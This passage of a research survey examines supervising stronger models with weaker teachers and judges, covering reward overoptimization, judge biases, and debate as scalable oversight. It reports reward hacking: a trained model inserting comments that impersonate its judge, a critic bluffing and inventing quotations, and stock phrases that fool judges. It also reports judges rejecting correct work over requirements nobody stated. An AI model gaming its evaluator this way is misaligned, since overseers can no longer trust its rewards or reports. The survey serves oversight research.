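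The outcome check has its own weakness, because there is no push to enlarge when all of a student's answers to a problem are wrong. In an experiment with a larger teacher, most of a 1.7-billion-parameter student's answers were invalid. The new method stayed below 20% on Knights and Knaves, while ordinary distillation reached 40.5%.

### A teacher that had learned to write less

The changes a weak teacher undergoes during reinforcement learning can include habits unrelated to solving problems. On Binary Matrix, a puzzle task, the teacher's answers became much shorter between steps 30 and 45 of its training. When Park and colleagues measured the teacher's change from step 0, the student's answers kept getting shorter and its accuracy levelled off at 81.5%, lower than with reinforcement learning alone. When they measured it from step 45, after the teacher's answers had shortened, the student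 reached 96.0%. On another puzzle, Color Cube, measuring from a later step raised accuracy from 52.5% to 89.5%.

The method was supposed to leave the direction to the outcome check, but a preference for short answers can get in by two routes. If the student's correct answers happen to be shorter, the outcome check itself favours brevity, and the teacher's change enlarges that part of the push. The phase-in adds a bias too. Let $u_t = d_t \cdot g_t$, and let $\lambda_+$ and $\lambda_-$ be the strengths applied when the push agrees with the teacher's change and when it opposes it. If the two cases balance out on average, the extra push still has an average size of

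$$\frac{\lambda_+ - \lambda_-}{2}\;\mathbb{E}\,|u_t|$$

in the teacher's direction. It disappears only when the two strengths are equal, which in the Binary Matrix run took 75 updates.

Park and colleagues acknowledge that a later starting point affects every part of the measured difference, not just length. The gain could come partly from removing other early habits. A developer also has to notice the problem first. Here a plot of answer length was enough to reveal it, but a bias towards certain arguments or a certain tone would be harder to spot.

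*Waypoint-OPD* (2026) detects inconsistent changes automatically, using a checkpoint from the middle of the teacher's reinforcement learning. It suppresses the change where the early and late halves of training changed the teacher in opposite directions. The method had the best average in all six comparisons with other distillation methods. It might not detect the shortening on Binary Matrix, though, because a habit that appears early and then stays isn't a reversal.

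### What carries over from stronger teachers

Reinforcement learning produced the most useful teachers of both kinds, and both seem to give worse guidance late in an answer. When Feng and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on answers of up to 2,000 tokens, it averaged 48.8% on two AIME exams after 40 updates. With answers of up to 6,000 tokens, it averaged 45.6%, even though its habits had moved further in the direction of the teacher's change.

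The advice to bring teacher and student closer together doesn't apply when the teacher is weaker. A warm-up on teacher answers, or a teacher with similar next-token preferences, makes the student's text more familiar to the teacher. This helps if the teacher's way of working is better, but a student that is already ahead would lose its advantage. In Feng and colleagues' experiments, the Qwen3 students improved without the rise in shared tokens that Li and colleagues saw in successful distillation. With a weak teacher, a falling reverse KL can be a sign that the student is getting worse.

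Discarding text unfamiliar to the teacher also does more harm when the student is the better model, because that text may include the student's best work. An answer key can protect correct answers from a teacher that penalizes them. For example, the sign filter of Gan and colleagues drops every correct answer with a negative score, so the student at least doesn't unlearn it.

A weak model may understand work that is unfamiliar to it. In the handoff tests of *O$^2$PD*, the smaller model could build on a stronger model's good work, which it might not have produced itself. A weak teacher may therefore penalize a student's clever step but still give useful scores to what follows it.

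Most of the successful methods in this section still depend on an answer key. Park and colleagues use one to train the student, and Feng and colleagues rely on a teacher that was trained with one. People supervising a more capable AI system would often have no answer key for their task. They could train a small model on problems they can check and apply what training changed in it to problems they can't, but these experiments both trained and tested on checkable tasks. Judging open-ended replies is closer to the real problem, and Burns and colleagues recovered the least on that task.

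## Written grades, critiques and debate as ways to oversee unfamiliar work

Developers can also ask a model to write a judgement of a student's finished answer. They often do this for open-ended tasks that have no answer key. Some have no alternative, because many companies with leading models sell access to the models' text but keep the token probabilities private.

### Two questions about one wrong answer

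In the wrong answer "5 × 4 = 20", the 20 got a slightly positive token score because it was the obvious way to continue the text. A model judge instead gets the problem and the finished answer, and is asked whether the answer is correct. It can work out that 3 × 4 + 2 = 14 and compare that with the student's 20.

In the critique study described earlier, most of the errors the teacher listed when asked were real, even after prefixes from which it almost never recovered. But a judge also writes its verdict one token at a time after reading the student's text, so a persuasive wrong argument can still mislead it.

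Some methods replace the written verdict with a learned one. Cui, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting On-policy Adversarial Black-Box Distillation*, examine GAD, which trains a critic to tell the teacher's answers from the student's and rewards the student with the critic's score. If $D$ is that score, $y$ the teacher's answer and $y_1, \dots, y_N$ the student's, the critic minimizes

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln\bigl(1 + e^{D(y_i) - D(y)}\bigr).$$

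Suppose the teacher's answer scores 1 and the student has written one good and one bad answer. A critic that scores both 0 has a loss of 0.31, lower than the 0.41 for a critic that scores them +1 and −1. The critic's training therefore discourages it from separating good answers from bad ones, which the student's training depends on. In about 15% of groups in a real run, the scores had less than a quarter of the spread found across all answers.

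### Rising grades and falling quality

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured what happens when a language model is optimized hard against a learned grade. They used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges and treated its score as the "gold" score. They trained smaller reward models, the proxies, to predict its preferences, and then optimized a language model against a proxy. The gold score rose and then fell, while the proxy's score kept rising.

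With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ for constants that depend on the proxy, the gold score followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d(\alpha - \beta \ln d).$$

Best-of-*n* means sampling *n* answers and keeping the one that the proxy scores highest. Under the first formula, the gain falls to zero at twice the distance where it peaks. Under the second, for reinforcement learning, it falls to zero at 2.7 times the distance where it peaks. Larger proxies and more training data raised the gold score. A penalty for moving away from the starting model only had the same effect as stopping earlier.

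More data helps slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, find that the achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\ln M,\; K\}},$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy and $K$ is the permitted KL divergence. If $K$ is not the limit, going from 1,000 comparisons to a million raises the gain by only 41%. Their theory assumes that comparisons give no information about answers outside the data. Real reward models can generalize to new answers, but the law still fitted experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model closely.

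The same rise and fall occurs when the reward comes from a rubric, a list of criteria for a good answer. In a medical experiment from *Rubric Dropout* (2026), the trusted score on a harder, separate test peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the proxy score climbed to 72%.

### Text from unfamiliar models

Reward models also lose accuracy on unfamiliar text before anyone optimizes against them. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) describes an experiment in which accuracy fell from 72.3% to 65.7% when researchers randomly replaced some words in the answers. Implicit reward models, which compute their score from a log ratio of two models' token probabilities, did worse than explicit ones on answers from a different model. Feng and colleagues also use such a ratio to score a weak teacher's change.

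Reasoning in words before giving a score seems to help critics score more accurately. *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) compares two critics that predict how well a partial answer will turn out. One outputs a number directly and the other reasons in words first. The critic that reasons first had a modestly lower squared error on problems like those in its training data, and less than half the other critic's error on harder problems from the 2024 AIME.

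### Plausible mistakes

In *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025), 15 models solved problems and judged one another's solutions. Judges were far less likely to catch an error when the solution came from a stronger model. Problem difficulty doesn't explain this, because it had no consistent effect on how often judges caught wrong answers. Judges did recognise correct answers less often on hard problems.

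Wrong proofs from strong models are a hard test for a grader. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) collected 200 solutions to recent competition problems from three leading models of the time. Human experts spent more than 500 hours marking the 1,860 steps in these solutions. A 72-billion-parameter process reward model, which rates each step of a solution, had scored 78.3 out of 100 at finding the first error on an older benchmark, but it scored 37.3 on this one. GPT-4.1's published scores imply that it accepted about 98% of the correct steps and 86% of the wrong ones. GPT-5, a stronger model, averaged 86.5% accuracy across correct and wrong steps.

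The marking convention explains part of GPT-4.1's result. The experts marked every step that built on an earlier mistake as wrong, so a judge would lose a point for accepting "5 × 4 = 20" in such a step, even though the multiplication is correct. The convention doesn't explain the process reward model's fall, because that model only had to find the first error.

Even GPT-5 was unreliable when every proof it judged was wrong. In *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (2025), it accepted seven of 48 flawed proofs for two hard problems from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. Neither including a correct solution in the prompt nor taking a majority vote over five judgements made it reliable.

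Voting fails if a judge makes the same mistake every time. *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026) describes a model that graded one proof 16 times and gave it 7 points each time, while the human grade was 5. In one of the 16 responses, the model mentioned the error but dismissed it as a typo. The paper identifies this consistent overgrading, rather than random variation, as the main failure on its benchmark.

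### Correct answers by unusual routes

Most judges lean towards accepting answers, but some reject too many correct ones. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) collects error rates from several studies. A general language model accepted 33.6% of wrong answers on a mathematics benchmark and rejected 16.2% of correct ones. A specialised reward model, AceMath-7B-RM, accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of correct ones. The wrong answers in AceMath's test contained artificial errors, which may be easier to spot than a model's natural mistakes.

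A model grader can reject a correct solution because its method is unfamiliar. In *SLMJury* (2026), 60–65% of the three best small judges' errors came from accepting wrong answers, but these judges also sometimes rejected correct competition solutions that used uncommon notation or derivations. *When LLMs Help -- and Hurt -- Teaching Assistants in Proof-Based Courses* (2026) reports that a model grader sometimes marked students down because their approach differed from the instructor's. On solution quality, the model agreed with graduate assistants 67% of the time, while undergraduate assistants agreed with the graduate assistants 87% of the time.

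Judges can also go wrong by taking the task too literally or by adding requirements to it. *QEDBENCH* (2026) includes problems that ask for a proof of a false statement. Some solvers correctly gave a counterexample, and judges took points off because the solvers hadn't followed the instructions. On another such problem, judges praised invented proofs that human graders gave zero. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) finds model reviewers rejecting correct programs for breaking requirements that nobody had stated.

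These rejections matter most when the student is the better model. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) argues that accepting a wrong answer teaches flawed reasoning, while rejecting a correct one only withholds a reward. But withholding a reward can also do harm in methods such as GRPO. If the judge accepts the ordinary solutions to a problem and rejects a correct but unusual one, training makes the unusual one less likely, much as a weak teacher's token score does.

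### Judges and models that resemble them

A judge is more likely to accept a wrong answer if it wrote that answer itself. *Verification Mirage* (2026) gave six models the same sets of wrong answers to questions about medical images, without revealing which model had written them. The odds of accepting a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times as high when the judge had written it, after adjusting for how lenient each judge was and how convincing each writer's errors were. A judge that accepts 30% of other models' wrong answers would accept between 50% and 79% of its own.

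The preference extends to other models that make similar mistakes. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measure similarity as

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}},$$

where $c_{\text{obs}}$ is how often two models choose the same option on multiple-choice questions, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is how often they would do so by chance, given their accuracies. If two models are each right on 80% of four-option questions, chance agreement is 65%. Actual agreement of 80% would give a $\kappa$ of 0.42.

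Goel and colleagues found that all nine judge models they tested gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, even after controlling for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B judged a small Qwen model to be right 71% of the time and a larger Llama model 67% of the time, although the Llama model was more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51%, compared with 41% for the Qwen model). The judged answers were free text, so the gap between 71% and 41% may not be due to leniency alone, but the reversed ranking is hard to explain by the difference in format.

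Developers who want one model to serve as both teacher and judge face a conflict. Token scores usually worked best when the teacher shared the student's origin, but a shared origin also makes it harder for a judge to detect errors that both models make. Switching to a different judge may help less over time, since Goel and colleagues find that models' mistakes become more alike as models become more capable. *Checking the Checkers* cites a related estimate that nine leading judges together provide only about two independent votes.

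### Critique and debate

Scalable oversight is the search for ways to judge AI work that the overseer could not easily produce or check alone. One approach gives the judge a critique from another model. In debate, two models argue opposite sides and a weaker judge, human or model, decides between them. Researchers often compare debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes a 2024 experiment in which judges agreed more with stronger consultants and became less accurate as a result.

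Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, used Elo, the chess rating system, to rate models separately as debaters and as judges. On a set of questions about common misconceptions, more capable models were better judges but no better as debaters. This suggests that a capable judge can withstand a persuasive debater. But when the overseen model was 400 Elo points ahead in general ability, debate had an estimated success rate of 51.7%, barely above the 50% a judge would get by picking a side at random. This estimate comes from straight lines fitted to the ratings, not from a direct test.

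Elasky and colleagues tested a less resource-intensive arrangement on programming and visual logic puzzles, where they could check every verdict. A strong model proposes an answer, and a second copy of the model acts as a critic, agreeing or disagreeing. A weaker judge then decides whether the answer is correct. The table shows macro-F1, which gives equal weight to identifying correct and wrong answers. The last two columns show how often the judge checked the answer itself in the reviewed cases where its verdict was right.

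| Debater and judge | Macro-F1, debate minus consultancy (points) | Judge checked, consultancy | Judge checked, debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B (code) | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash (logic) | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 (logic) | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B (code) | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B (code) | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

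In the three successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge treated the critic's claims as something to verify. In the other two, the critic had no such advantage, and the judge often just summarized what it had been told. The experiment can't show which condition matters more, because there were only five pairs and both conditions failed in the same ones. The first gain also shrank to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt.

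One independent critique gave nearly all of the benefit, since later rounds of argument added nothing measurable. The critique mainly stopped judges from accepting wrong answers. On the code tasks, replacing the critic with a second consultant did not help as much, so the benefit there did not come only from giving the judge more to read.

Debate may help people even where it doesn't help models. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), people chose between two claims about a little-known technology before and after reading a debate by Claude Opus 4.5. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy left accuracy about the same. The percentages are consistent with a group of 92 people, which would put the standard error of the final figure at about five percentage points. The improvement is statistically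 significant, but the final accuracy isn't clearly better than chance. The low starting accuracy also reflects the study's design, in which about half of the participants began with a false belief about the topic.

The results for model judges varied more than the paper's title suggests. With debate, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4% and Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though the fall was not significant at the 5% level.

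### Training against a judge

None of these tests used work that had been optimized to please the judge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) studied the effects of such optimization. They trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on competition-style mathematics, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. The judge read each solution eight times, and the reward was the share of favourable verdicts. The researchers used an answer key only to measure accuracy.

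The reward kept rising while accuracy peaked and then fell. The student learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge, and by 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its answers contained them. The judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became superficial. Its verdicts also became less accurate, although nobody had changed the judge.

The same process can spoil a teacher's token scores. In both cases, the supervised model produces the work that its supervisor assesses. When it happens to write something the supervisor overrates, training makes that text more common, so the supervisor errs more often on the student's work. *Checking the Checkers* reports some errors that a student could exploit. A single symbol or a stock opening phrase, with no solution, fooled Llama-3-70B as a judge 80.6% of the time on average and OpenAI's o1 6.0% of the time.

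Accepting wrong answers is most dangerous on problems the student can rarely solve. Suppose the student solves 1% of them, and the judge accepts every correct answer and 15% of the wrong ones, about the rate at which GPT-5 accepted flawed olympiad proofs. Only about 6% of the accepted answers are then correct, so most of the reward goes to convincing mistakes.

An answer's summed token score falls as the student writes that answer more often, which limits the reward for repeating a trick. A judge's grade has no such limit. If a teacher would write a certain trick once in a million answers, a student that always uses it receives a total of −13.8, while a judge that wrongly accepts the trick gives full reward every time. The Qwen3-4B collapse shows that token scores can still fail to prevent this kind of problem in practice.

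The brake also pushes the student to copy its teacher, whereas a judge can recognise work that it couldn't have produced. In Kenton and colleagues' experiment, the judge solved 66.7% of the held-out problems itself, and the student trained on its verdicts peaked at 72.6%.

Adding a critic made training more stable. Kenton and colleagues had the same model write critiques of its own solutions, and rewarded the critic whenever the judge rejected the solution. Accuracy peaked at 74.7% and then stayed near that level, compared with a peak of 77.3% for training with the answer key. For tasks without an answer key, this stability matters more than the two extra points of accuracy, because developers can't tell when to stop training.

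The critic learned to exploit the judge too. In early runs without a length limit, it wrote longer and longer critiques and won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured long text. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this, but they leave little room to explain a subtle error. When the researchers weakened the judge, the critic often bluffed and invented quotations, though letting the solver reply recovered much of the lost accuracy. Kenton and colleagues conclude that players in debate training will probably learn to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them.

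### Questions, checks and abstentions

A teacher produces a token score for any text, including gibberish. Developers can discard the score, but they need an outside rule to decide when. An overseer that reads and writes can ask for an explanation, test a claim or decline to give a verdict.

There is little evidence that letting judges ask questions helps. Elasky and colleagues let judges question the debaters in a preliminary experiment and found no significant effect. Carro and colleagues also let the judge ask questions in their consultancy sessions, and people's accuracy didn't improve.

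Checking is more promising, especially when a critic points to something specific. In the programming tasks, a critic could name an input on which the program would fail, and a judge can check that one case far more easily than the whole program. But the gpt-oss judge checked much less often once it had a critic's opinion to rely on. Elasky and colleagues therefore recommend using debate to label answers only after measuring whether the critic outperforms the judge and whether the judge verifies the critic's claims.

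Disagreement between judges is a natural reason to abstain. In *Checking the Checkers*, answers on which model judges disagreed were mostly wrong. Human confidence may also help, since in Carro and colleagues' study, people who were very confident after a debate were more often right. Neither signal would have caught the proof that received 7 points 16 times in a row. Dropping every answer on which the judge is unsure can also remove a strong student's best work, just as discarding text unfamiliar to a weak teacher can.
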